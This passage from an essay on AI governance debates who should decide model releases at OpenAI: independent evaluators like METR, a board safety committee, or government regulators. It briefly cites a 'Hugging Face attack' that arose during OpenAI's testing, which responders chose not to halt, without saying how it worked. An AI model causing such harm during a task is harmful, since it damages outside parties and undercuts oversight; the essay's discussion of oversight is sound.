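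METR played this role after the Hugging Face incident and published a detailed report in late August. Korbak and colleagues say Altman promised in September to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They fear OpenAI could use their own dismissal to justify cutting back METR's work.

An evaluator that depends on the company for access has much the same independence problem as a director who depends on a founder for a board seat. The safety committee could reduce this problem by choosing the evaluator itself and receiving the reports directly. The evaluator still could not stop a release, so its findings would be most useful to directors with the authority to do so.

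### Expert managers or regulators

Some would object that directors should not overrule managers who know the technology far better. Directors who meet a few times a year could misread a test and delay a model that helps hospitals or fixes security flaws. The delay could also let a competitor with weaker safeguards take the market.

That is a good argument against letting directors design safety tests or choose training methods. It is a weaker argument against letting them ask for more evidence and wait for it, which is roughly how Kolter describes the committee's work. Expert managers also make mistakes, which can be hard to see from inside the company. In June, for example, OpenAI's own responders decided that they did not need to stop the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

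Another view is that neither managers nor directors should make the final decision. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* objects that the public is at the mercy of "a private company grading its own homework." Lehane (2026) explains in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI itself supports mandatory national safety rules. A regulator, unlike a single company's board, could make every developer wait for the same tests, so a cautious company would not lose customers to a reckless one.

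Governments don't yet decide releases this way. US officials reviewed Astra before its launch, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said they had asked for no changes. But the review was voluntary and was not an official clearance, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). The European Commission can evaluate a model only once it is on the market, which would be too late to stop an attack during testing like the one on Hugging Face.
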